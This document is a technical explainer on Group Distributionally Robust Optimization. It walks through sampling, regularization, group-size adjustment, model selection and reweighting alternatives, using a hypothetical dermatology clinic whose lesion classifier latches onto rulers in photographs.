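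$$\text{expected } \varepsilon_T \;\le\; \frac{2m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{10\,(R^2 G^2 + B^2 \ln m)}$$

Here $R$, $G$ and $B$ are upper limits on the size of the weights, the gradients and the loss. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With four groups and a loss that never exceeds 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes about 89,000 single-image steps, or roughly nine passes over the clinic's 10,000 images, even ignoring the first term in the parentheses.

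The convexity condition holds for a linear classifier on fixed features, where any local minimum is also a global one, but not for deep networks. The evidence for using the algorithm on deep networks is experimental. Sagawa and colleagues report that it behaved well on their networks and that its training time was within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data).

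Even in the convex case, if the algorithm draws its images repeatedly from a fixed training set, the bound applies only to the loss on that set. The worst-group loss may be higher on new patients, which is why weight decay and early stopping matter so much for this method.

### Filling the minibatches

Each training step uses a minibatch, a small set of images processed together. Sagawa and colleagues used 128 images per batch for their image networks. If the clinic drew 128 images at random, a batch would contain 1.28 malignant lesions without a ruler on average. About 28% of batches would contain none, since $0.99^{128} \approx 0.28$, and another 36% would contain exactly one, which gives a very noisy estimate of the group's loss.

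Absent groups can also distort the weights. If the code counts an absent group's loss as zero, the algorithm raises the cancers' weight only in the 72% of batches that contain them. Suppose the true loss is 0.7 on the cancers and 0.6 on benign lesions with a ruler. The algorithm would accumulate about 0.51 per batch for the cancers and 0.6 for the benign lesions, and would gradually treat the benign lesions as the worst group even though their true loss is lower.

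Group-balanced sampling avoids both problems by filling each batch with 32 images from every group. It is also closer to the algorithm above, which picks each group with equal probability. However, it repeats the rare images often, which gives the network many chances to memorize them. An epoch of 78 batches draws about 2,500 images from each group, so each of the 100 malignant lesions without a ruler appears about 25 times, while fewer than a third of the benign lesions without a ruler appear at all.

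### What the released code does

Sagawa and colleagues published their code with a sample command for each data set. The option `--robust` selects the Group DRO objective. The option `--reweight_groups` makes the data loader sample the groups equally and does not change the loss. None of the sample commands sets the step size for $q$, so anyone who copies them gets the default, which may not suit their data.

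The commands for Waterbirds and CelebA also deserve caution because they use light weight decay and long training, the same settings as the runs in which Group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA.

WILDS, a package of data sets and training scripts whose developers include Sagawa, also provides Group DRO. Its group loader samples a chosen number of groups, with equal probability by default, then takes a fixed number of images from each. One example in its documentation uses two groups per batch. With the clinic's four groups, that setting would leave each group out of half the batches, so the clinic should set the number to four.

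The Python class *experiments.algorithms.groupDRO* follows the batch version described above. It starts with equal weights, computes each group's mean loss in the batch, and updates the weights before the network. It stops with an error if the loader does not sample the groups equally. The version in GOOD, a library for graph data, skips any group that is absent from the batch and resets all the weights to one at the start of every batch, so the weights cannot accumulate. With the ruler losses and a step size of 0.1, the worst group would get about 27% of the weight in every batch, however long training went on. A clinic adapting this code would have to either store the weights between batches or use a much larger step size.

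### Later improvements to the algorithm

The bound above implies that the number of images needed for a given error $\varepsilon$ grows as $m^2 \ln m / \varepsilon^2$. Drawing one image from every group at each step reduces this to $m \ln m / \varepsilon^2$, a rate that *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) gives for stochastic mirror descent, the general method behind the exponentiated-gradient update. The reduction is a factor of $m$, which is 4 for the clinic's groups and 256 for the groups that seven artifacts would produce.

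Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, gave algorithms with faster rates than earlier ones and proved a lower bound showing that their rate for Group DRO is essentially the best possible. The method in the 2024 paper is faster still because it exploits the finite size of the training set. It uses variance reduction, which corrects noisy gradients with occasional more accurate ones, and improves on the previous best rate by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of groups. This factor is 2 for four groups and 16 for 256.

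Lijun Zhang and co-authors (2025) give an algorithm for batches of varying composition. The number of images can change from step to step, whereas earlier algorithms required either one or $m$ at every step. The algorithm treats training as a game in which one player adjusts the model and the other adjusts the group weights after seeing only some of the losses. The same situation arises in the clinic when a batch is missing a group. A standard correction for missing losses is to divide each observed loss by the probability of observing it. For the cancers without a ruler, a loss of 0.7 would count as about 0.97 in the 72% of batches where they appear, which restores the correct average.

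These analyses assume convex losses, so they offer little guidance on how fast a deep network will train. With four groups, balanced batches probably provide most of the practical benefit.

Group DRO lets the proportions of the groups vary but assumes that the images within each group stay the same. If all the clinic's rulers are white plastic, a test set with metal rulers is not a mixture of the training groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) changes the objective to allow for shifts within each group as well. Before each update, its algorithm moves an image's features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights and the network as before. The maximum distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, so it would be nine times as large for the clinic's 100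 malignant lesions without a ruler as for its 8,100 benign ones.

To test this, they left blond men with glasses out of the CelebA training data, then tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data, and their method reached 72.1%. The improvement is large, but the remaining drop shows that a model can be robust to changes in group proportions and still do much worse on new kinds of images. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also allows for uncertainty within each group and uses a similar three-step algorithm, with convergence results under standard assumptions.

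### When one group is very hard or mislabeled

Group DRO compares groups by their loss, whether or not that loss can be reduced. Suppose some early melanomas look so much like moles that no network can get the loss below 0.9 on malignant lesions without a ruler. The largest group loss is then at least 0.9, so the objective is the same whether the loss on benign lesions with a ruler is 0.05 or 0.85. Nearly all the weight moves to the group that cannot improve, and the other groups can get worse uncorrected until one of them also reaches 0.9. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss from each group's loss would solve this, but the clinic rarely knows that number.

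Wrong diagnoses can do similar damage. Suppose that 20 of the 100 images labeled as malignant without a ruler show benign lesions, and that the network ignores rulers and otherwise judges lesions perfectly. It cannot distinguish these 20 from the 9,000 benign lesions with correct labels, so it must give all of them the same probability of malignancy, $p$. The mislabeled group then has a mean loss of $-0.2 \ln p$, and the benign groups have a mean loss of $-\ln(1-p)$. ERM would choose $p = 20/9{,}020$, or about 0.2%. Group DRO minimizes the larger of the two losses, so it would choose the point where they are equal, $p \approx 24.5\%$.

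So 20 wrong labels would lead the network to give thousands of harmless lesions a 25% chance of being cancer. With a 50% cut-off, it would still classify them as benign, but a clinic that refers patients at a 10% risk would refer everyone with one of these lesions.

Waterbirds contains errors of this kind, with three landbird species labeled as waterbirds. Jo and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% for Group DRO with the released labels and 94.1% with corrected ones. Part of that gain may come from fairer scoring on the test images rather than better training. The clinic can look for the same problem by having a dermatologist review the images with the highest loss in the group with most of the weight. If many of the diagnoses are wrong, correcting them will help more than further training.

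## Regularizing Group DRO and selecting the model

Group DRO lowers the worst group's loss on the training images, but the clinic wants good results on new patients. A large network can classify every training image correctly and still fail on new images from a minority group. Group DRO therefore needs regularization, usually weight decay or early stopping, to keep the network from fitting the training data too closely. The clinic has to choose the regularization strength with a validation set that contains very few images from the group it worries about most.

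### Why Group DRO changes little once the network fits every image

Suppose the clinic trains the network until it fits all the training images. The mean loss is 0.0001 on benign lesions without a ruler, 0.0004 on benign lesions with one, 0.001 on malignant lesions without one and 0.0002 on malignant lesions with one. ERM's objective, the average loss over all images, is about 0.00015. Group DRO's objective, the largest group loss, is 0.001. Neither can fall below zero, so the network is close to optimal for both, and switching from one to the other would barely change it.

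The training signal has also nearly vanished. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude one minus that class's probability, which is about 0.70 for an image with a loss of 1.2 and 0.001 for an image with a loss of 0.001. The group weights hardly change either. With a step size of 0.01 and a difference of 0.001 between two groups' losses, one group's weight would take about 69,000 updates, or nearly 900 epochs of 78 batches, to double relative to the other's.

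A network can reach such low losses by using the ruler to classify most lesions and memorizing the exceptions. Memorizing 100 photographs of cancers without rulers does not help it classify a new one. The resulting difference between a group's training and test results is its generalization gap.

Sagawa and colleagues observed this when they trained standard pretrained networks to convergence. They used ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, for Waterbirds (300 epochs) and CelebA (50 epochs), and the language model BERT for MultiNLI (20 epochs). On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% for both ERM and Group DRO, although both had fitted the training set almost perfectly. On MultiNLI, it was 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for Group DRO.

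Waterbirds is a partial exception, with 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for Group DRO. The objectives differ until the network fits its training data, so the two runs can end at different networks, both with training loss near zero. This may explain the 17-point gap, but Group DRO did much better with regularization.

### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the network's weights to the objective:

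$$\min_\theta \; \Big\{ \max_g L_g(\theta) + \lambda \|\theta\|_2^2 \Big\}$$

Memorizing individual images tends to require larger weights, so with a large enough $\lambda$ the penalty outweighs the reduction in training loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from the usual ResNet50 value of 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. In separate runs they kept the usual value and stopped early, after one epoch for the image networks and three for BERT. The table gives the worst-group accuracies.

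| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard settings** | | | | |
| Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| **Strong weight decay** | | | | |
| Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| **Early stopping** | | | | |
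| Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

(In some early-stopping rows the test figure is higher than the training figure. The training figure probably averages over the epoch, while the network was still improving.)

Regularization helped Group DRO and generally hurt ERM. When a network cannot fit every image, the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Under ERM these tend to be the rare images, because errors on them add little to the mean loss. Group DRO prevents the network from neglecting a whole group this way, because that group's loss would become the objective. Adding strong weight decay to the clinic's existing classifier without changing the rest of its training would therefore probably make the ruler problem worse.

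Regularization reduced average test accuracy slightly. For Group DRO on CelebA, accuracy was 94.7% with standard settings, 93.5% with strong weight decay and 91.8% with early stopping.

Stronger weight decay did not improve BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 10, and the results were similar to or worse than those with no penalty. Early stopping did help, raising Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

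Anyone who copies these values of $\lambda$ should also copy the learning rates. ResNet50 uses batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs, so shrinking a layer's weights leaves its outputs the same but makes each later training step change the layer more. Sagawa and colleagues had to lower the learning rate as they raised the penalty, from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds. At each step of stochastic gradient descent, the penalty shrinks the weights by a fraction proportional to the learning rate times $\lambda$. On Waterbirds that fraction rose by a factor of 100, while $\lambda$ rose by a factor of 10,000.

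### Adjusting for group size

Even with strong weight decay, the generalization gap differs between groups. In the Waterbirds network with $\lambda = 1.0$, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Two groups with the same training loss can therefore perform very differently on new images, so it makes sense to aim for a lower training loss on the smaller one.

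Sagawa and colleagues did this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \Big\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. The square root comes from generalization bounds, which often shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. The table applies the adjustment to the ruler data with $C = 2$ and invented losses from late in training.

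| Group | Images | Training loss | $2/\sqrt{n_g}$ | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no ruler | 8,100 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| Benign, ruler | 900 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 100 | 0.12 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| Malignant, ruler | 900 | 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.217 |

Without the adjustment, the worst group is the benign lesions with a ruler, and Group DRO would move weight toward them. With it, the worst group is the malignant lesions without a ruler, whose low training loss comes from only 100 images. If training made all four adjusted losses equal, this group's training loss would be 0.178 lower than that of the benign lesions without a ruler.

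The added term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ does not depend on the network's weights, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. It affects training only through the group weights, whose exponential update uses $L_g + C/\sqrt{n_g}$ instead of $L_g$. In ERM it would only add a constant to the objective, so it would have no effect.

On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best value of $C$ was 2. At $C = 4$ the network did better on waterbirds on land but worse on the much larger group of landbirds on land. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance given the size of the test group. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) applied Group DRO to the final layer alone and also found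 that the adjustment helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA or MultiNLI.

Group size probably explains the difference. With $C = 2$, the adjustments for the smallest and largest groups differ by 0.23 on Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, and by 0.05 on CelebA, where it has 1,387. The clinic's smallest group is much closer in size to that of Waterbirds, so the adjustment is worth trying. It should be computed from the number of training images only. If 50 of the 100 malignant lesions without a ruler remain for training, their adjustment at $C = 2$ is 0.283.

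### Network size, fixed weights and pretraining

If a network fails on minority groups because it can memorize them, a smaller network might do better. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by varying model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). They used reweighting, multiplying each image's loss by a fixed number, one divided by its group's share of the training data, so that all groups count equally.

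On CelebA, they trained a 10-layer ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. As the width grew, training error fell to zero and average test error improved, but worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed pretrained network. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Among classifiers large enough to fit every training image, the lowest was 42.4%.

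Large networks could learn the same features as small ones and memorize only the examples those features don't fit. Their explanation is that, of the ways to fit the training data perfectly, training tends to find one that requires little memorization. In the ruler data, a network that relies on the ruler has to memorize the 1,000 images that contradict it. If the lesion's visible features give the right answer for 85% of images, a network that relies on them has to memorize 1,500. Relying on the ruler therefore takes less memorization, even though the ruler is useless on the minority groups.

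Simulated data supported this account. The researchers generated 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, with a misleading feature that was much less noisy than the real one. A small model had a worst-group test error of 28.5%, while the largest models leveled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the misleading feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, larger models no longer did worse. The clinic could use a smaller network, but that would lower average accuracy. Regularizing a large network more strongly has a similar drawback, and stronger regularization had little effect on the small models.

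Reweighting has the same weakness as Group DRO here. If the loss on every image is zero, any weighted sum of the losses is also zero. Weighting groups for a different test distribution is known as importance weighting, and Sagawa and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which it had little effect on neural networks unless they were also regularized.

Better pretraining may help without further tuning. Yang and colleagues compared networks pretrained on three increasingly large datasets: ImageNet-1K, the usual collection of ordinary photographs, ImageNet-21K, and SWAG. Worst-group accuracy improved consistently with dataset size. Supervised pretraining, which uses labeled images, beat self-supervised pretraining in most of their experiments. The choice between ResNets and vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had no consistent effect. Since they compared general-purpose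 collections, it remains open whether pretraining on medical images would work better for the clinic.

### Regularizing the embedding

Weight decay limits every weight in the network, regardless of its function. A more targeted penalty applies only to the part of the embedding (the feature vector passed to the final linear layer) that encodes the artifact. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds such a penalty to Group DRO in a method called SCER.

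In the ruler data, SCER would compute the mean embedding of each of the four groups. It would then take the difference between the means for lesions with and without a ruler in each class, and average the two differences to get a direction that represents the ruler. To get a direction that represents the disease, it would take the difference between the malignant and benign means, separately for lesions with and without a ruler, and average those two differences.

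Let $s$ be the change in the classifier's score along the ruler direction and $c$ the change along the disease direction, both in standard deviations of the score. The training objective is then

$$L_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\, s - \lambda_{\text{core}}\, c$$

so training lowers $s$ and raises $c$. The two new constants set the strength of each effect.

The justification is a formula for the worst-group error in a simplified setting. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and the minority groups are the worst, the error is

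$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s - c}{2}\right)$$

With $s = 1$ and $c = 2$, this gives an error of 30.9% on the minority groups and $\Phi(-1.5)$, or 6.7%, on the majority groups. If training removed the effect of the ruler and left $c$ unchanged, every group would have an error of 15.9%. The derivation assumes that the embeddings in every group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and that the training data contain almost no minority images. These conditions do not hold exactly for deep networks, so the formula motivates the penalty but does not guarantee that it works.

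The reported gains over Group DRO depend heavily on which baseline result is used. In their main results, Park and colleagues report worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 91.2% for SCER and 78.6% for Group DRO, taking the second figure from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The search ranges they list for image networks cover the learning rate and batch size but not weight decay, which may explain why plain Group DRO did so much worse there than in the 2019 experiments.

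They also compared SCER with early-stopped Group DRO. SCER then led by one point on Waterbirds (91.7% against 90.7%) and by 1.3 points on CelebA (91.9% against 90.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points for Group DRO). Its lead was larger on MultiNLI (77.9% against 73.5%), but Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 77.7% with early-stopped Group DRO alone, possibly on a slightly different setup.

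A related method, ElRep, penalizes the overall size and complexity of the embeddings. Park and colleagues report that its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 91.4%, equal to SCER's. On MetaShift, a data set of cats and dogs against indoor and outdoor backgrounds, it reached only 72.1%, while Group DRO reached 85.6%. A clinic would do better to tune weight decay and early stopping first, and to consider a penalty on the embeddings only if results are still poor.

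### Setting up the search

The main settings to tune are the weight decay $\lambda$, the stopping point, the size adjustment $C$, the learning rate and the step size for the group weights. Trying every combination takes many training runs. Sagawa and colleagues tested three values of $\lambda$ on each image data set and tried $C$ from 0 to 5 at only one of those values, which took eight runs per data set instead of the 18 in the full grid. With the best stopping epoch for each run, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

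The clinic could follow the same plan:

1. Set $C$ to zero and train with $\lambda$ at 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. For each value, use the highest learning rate at which the training loss falls steadily.
2. After every epoch, measure the accuracy of each group on the validation set and save the network.
3. Keep the network with the best worst-group accuracy from each run, and compare the four.
4. At the best $\lambda$, train again with $C$ at 1, 2 and 3.
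5. Train the chosen setting again with two other random seeds, to see how much the result depends on chance.

A step size of 0.01 for the group weights is a reasonable starting point. Park and colleagues use it as their default and search values between 0.001 and 0.1.

Random search is an alternative to grid search when several settings matter at once. Yang and colleagues drew 16 random combinations for each method, picked the best on the validation set and then reran it with three seeds. This tests 16 values of every setting, whereas a grid of 16 runs over two settings tests only four values of each.

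Values that work on one data set can fail on another. Nguyen and colleagues found that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.7% with $\lambda = 0.0001$ and 87.8% with $\lambda = 0.1$, but that training failed altogether with $\lambda = 1$. On Waterbirds the choice mattered much less, with 86.8% at 0.0001 and 86.5% at 1. (Their 81.7% on CelebA is about twice the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues measured with the same $\lambda$, probably because Nguyen and colleagues kept the best epoch and Sagawa and colleagues trained to the end.)

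Batch size matters when the smallest group is tiny, because group-balanced sampling can repeat the same rare image several times in a large batch. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the final layer on very few labeled images, they searched only batch sizes smaller than the smallest group, so for a group of 17 they tried 4, 8 and 16.

### When to stop, and what the learning curves show

The measure used to pick the stopping point can matter as much as the training method. Yang and colleagues tested several stopping rules on six data sets and many methods, comparing each rule with the best stopping point in hindsight. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by 15.0 points on average and by 30.9 points on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which needs no artifact labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points on average.

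But worst-class accuracy would be a poor choice for the clinic, because the ruler rule scores 90% on it and would be chosen over a network that judges the lesion and is right 85% of the time in every group. The clinic has artifact labels for its validation images and should use them. Even in the benchmark, selecting by worst-class accuracy lowered the result by 5.0 points on CelebA.

A single number per epoch also doesn't show why a result is poor. Plotting training and validation accuracy separately for each group gives a better idea of what to change.

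| Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 100% in every group | Much lower in the worst group, or jumping between epochs | Too little regularization | Raise $\lambda$, or stop earlier |
| Low or erratic in at least one group | Similarly low or erratic | Too much regularization, or too high a learning rate | Lower $\lambda$, then the learning rate |
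| Good in every group | Much lower in the smallest group only | Uneven generalization gaps | Raise $C$ |
| Better in small groups than in large ones | Better in small groups than in large ones | $C$ too large | Lower $C$ |
| Good in every group, but below 100% | Only slightly lower | Settings about right | Keep them |

The first pattern appeared in the Waterbirds runs of Nguyen and colleagues. Group DRO's training accuracy stayed close to 100%, while validation accuracy became unstable after about 100 epochs. The second appeared on CelebA with $\lambda = 1$, where the network and the group weights never settled. Sagawa and colleagues saw the fourth on Waterbirds with $C = 4$.

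For the ruler data, one validation check per epoch may be too few at the start. Group-balanced sampling repeats images from the smallest groups many times each epoch, so the network could begin to memorize them before the first check. Measuring validation accuracy every 20 batches for the first few epochs would catch this.

### How noisy the selection is

All these comparisons depend on a few validation images. If a group contains $n$ images and the network's true accuracy on it is $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The table shows this error when the true accuracy is 80%.

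| Validation images in the group | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | ±24.8 |
| 20 | 8.9 | ±17.5 |
| 50 | 5.7 | ±11.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | ±7.8 |
| 246 | 2.6 | ±5.0 |

(The intervals use the normal approximation, which is crude for the smallest groups. With 10 images the upper end would exceed 100%.)

An interval of ±5 points therefore requires about 246 images. A validation set drawn at random would need about 24,600 images to contain that many malignant lesions without a ruler, more than twice as many as the clinic has in total.

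Suppose the clinic sets aside for validation 20 of its malignant lesions without a ruler. It compares two networks whose true accuracies on that group are 90% and 80%. If their errors are independent, the worse network scores higher about 13% of the time, and the two tie another 12% of the time.

Comparing more settings makes the best validation score less reliable. If 12 networks all have a true accuracy of 80% on this group, the best of them will score about 93% on average, again assuming independent errors. The inflation should be smaller in practice because networks tend to misclassify the same difficult images. But the clinic is also choosing among many epochs of every run, which adds chances for a high score by luck. The chosen network's validation score is therefore too high, and the clinic should report accuracy from the test set.

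Taking the lowest of several group accuracies introduces an error in the opposite direction. If a network's true accuracy is 80% in every group, and only the group of 20 is small enough for noise to matter, its worst-group validation accuracy will average about 76.5%, because a score below 80% in the small group lowers the minimum but a score above 80% doesn't raise it.

These problems are worse than they appear on the standard benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues built a more balanced validation set for Waterbirds, and they warn that selection would be harder and noisier with one as skewed as the training set. Their test results are noisy too. Group DRO's 88.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA has a standard error of 2.3 points, which implies that the worst group has fewer than 200 test images, in a data set with more than 160,000 training images. Differences of a point or two between methods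 on CelebA therefore mean little on a single test set.

The clinic can use five-part cross-validation to choose settings as well as to test. If its test set has 30 malignant lesions without a ruler, pooling the validation results for the other 70 gives a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 8.9 for 20 images. Each run would train on about 56 of those 70 lesions. The seven settings in the plan above would take 35 runs, before any repeats with other seeds.

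If two settings are still within a standard error of each other, the clinic can compare their neighbors, since a value of $\lambda$ whose neighbors also do well is a safer choice than one whose neighbors do poorly. The clinic can also average each group's validation accuracy over a few consecutive checks before choosing the stopping point, so that the choice doesn't depend on one lucky epoch.

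## Reweighting, subsampling and last-layer retraining

Group DRO updates its group weights during training. Reweighting uses the same four groups but fixes the weights in advance. Subsampling discards images until the groups are the same size. Last-layer retraining trains the network as usual, then refits only its final layer. All three are easier to run than Group DRO and perform nearly as well on most of the standard data sets.

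### Reweighting

Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a fixed number that depends on the image's group. The usual choice is inversely proportional to the size of the group. With $N$ images, $m$ groups and $n_g$ images in group $g$, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{g(i)}\, \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)), \qquad w_g = \frac{N}{m\, n_g}$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of image $i$. The factor $m$ only scales the weights so that they average 1 over the training set. The table shows the weights for the ruler data, along with the number of images that subsampling would keep.

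| Group | Images | Weight | Images × weight | Kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no ruler | 8,100 | 0.31 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Benign, ruler | 900 | 2.78 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Malignant, ruler | 900 | 2.78 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 10,000 | 400 |

The weighted loss equals the plain mean of the four group losses. For the partly trained classifier from the Group DRO example, the malignant lesions without a ruler supply 10% of the ordinary mean loss and 60% of the weighted one. Half of the weighted images are malignant whether or not they contain a ruler, so the ruler no longer helps to predict the class. (The clinic's real rate is 10%, so the network's probabilities will be too high until someone corrects them.)

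### Weighting the loss or drawing groups equally often

The clinic can apply these weights by drawing images at random and multiplying each image's loss by its weight, or by drawing from every group with equal probability and leaving the losses unchanged. The gradient has the same expected value either way, but its noise differs.

A random batch of 128 images contains 1.28 malignant lesions without a ruler on average, with a standard deviation of 1.13. Each has a weight of 25, so the group's total weight in the batch averages 32, with a standard deviation of 28. If the clinic instead samples the groups with equal probability, the mean is still 32, but the standard deviation is 4.9. If it fills every batch with exactly 32 images per group, the total doesn't vary.

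In published experiments, "reweighting" often means sampling the groups equally. Sagawa and colleagues did this in their comparison with Group DRO, citing a 2018 study by Buda and others that found it more effective than similar methods.

The clinic should not combine equal sampling with the weights in the table, because malignant lesions without a ruler would then make up 81% of the objective.

### Why the weights lose their effect

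Fixed weights, like Group DRO's, have no effect on a loss of zero. Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, though, so it is worth checking whether the weights keep some influence. Write $z$ for the margin of an image, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$, or roughly $e^{-z}$ when $z$ is large, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

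$$w\, e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}$$

Weighting an image's loss by $w$ therefore acts like reducing its margin by $\ln w$. The largest weight in the ruler data is 81 times the smallest, which amounts to a margin difference of $\ln 81 \approx 4.4$. This difference is large early in training, when margins may be 1 or 2, but negligible if training continues until they reach 100.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) make this argument exact for linear classifiers in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, unregularized logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest gap between them. Only the images closest to the boundary determine its position, and positive weights do not change which images those are. Reweighting therefore needs weight decay or early stopping, either of which keeps the margins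 small.

### Subsampling

To subsample, the clinic keeps all 100 malignant lesions without a ruler, picks 100 images at random from each of the other groups, and trains on these 400 images with the ordinary loss. Idrissi and colleagues draw the subset once, before training. Drawing a new subset every epoch would gradually expose the network to all 8,100 benign lesions without a ruler, much as equal sampling does.

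Subsampling can work without strong regularization because it changes which images the network has to fit. To fit the full data set, a network that relies on the ruler has to memorize 1,000 exceptions, and one that relies on lesion features has to memorize 1,500. In the 400 images left after subsampling, those numbers fall to 200 and 60, so relying on the lesion takes less memorization. Reweighting keeps all the images, so the numbers stay at 1,000 and 1,500.

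Subsampling discards 96% of the images. If the losses vary about equally within each group, the weighted mean over all 10,000 images is as precise as a plain mean over 1,296 images drawn equally from the groups, compared with 400 after subsampling. The discarded images also include many kinds of benign lesion that the network will not see. This matters more for a network trained from scratch than for one that starts from pretrained features.

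### Whether fixed weights can match Group DRO

Fixed weights can match Group DRO in theory if the loss is convex in the network's weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove this with a minimax argument. Let $h(\theta, q) = \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$ be the loss with group weights $q$. It is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $q$. If $\theta$ comes from a closed, bounded and convex set, the order of minimization and maximization does not matter:

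$$\min_\theta \max_q h(\theta, q) = \max_q \min_\theta h(\theta, q)$$

Let $\theta^*$ solve the left side, which is the Group DRO problem, and let $q^*$ solve the right side. Then for every $\theta$ and $q$,

$$h(\theta^*, q) \le h(\theta^*, q^*) \le h(\theta, q^*)$$

The second inequality means that $\theta^*$ also minimizes the loss with the weights fixed at $q^*$.

However, $q^*$ is usually not the inverse-frequency weighting. In the earlier example of wrong diagnoses, ERM gave benign lesions a 0.2% probability of malignancy and Group DRO gave them 24.5%, while inverse-frequency weights would give 9.1%. Fixed weights of 62% on the mislabeled group and 38% on the benign lesions can reproduce the 24.5%, but calculating those weights requires knowing the 24.5% first. Sagawa and colleagues note that finding the right weights means solving a version of the Group DRO problem, so it saves no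 work.

For deep networks, the right weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with a data set of two points and a non-convex loss. The Group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. A simplified version with three possible networks and two groups shows why:

| Network | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss |
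|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO picks C. With group weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that sum to 1, the weighted losses are $w_2$ for A, $w_1$ for B and 0.6 for C. At least one of the weights is 0.5 or less, so A or B always has a lower weighted loss than C. This could not happen with a convex loss, because a network halfway between A and B would then have a loss of at most 0.5 on both groups, which is better than C.

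The counterexample proves that fixed weights can fail, but not that they usually do.

### What the experiments found

Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods in 2019, using the same weight decay values for each and choosing the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2021. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and data set, and trained five models with each combination. The table gives worst-group test accuracy from both comparisons.

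| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2019** | | | |
| ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Reweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| **2021** | | | |
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

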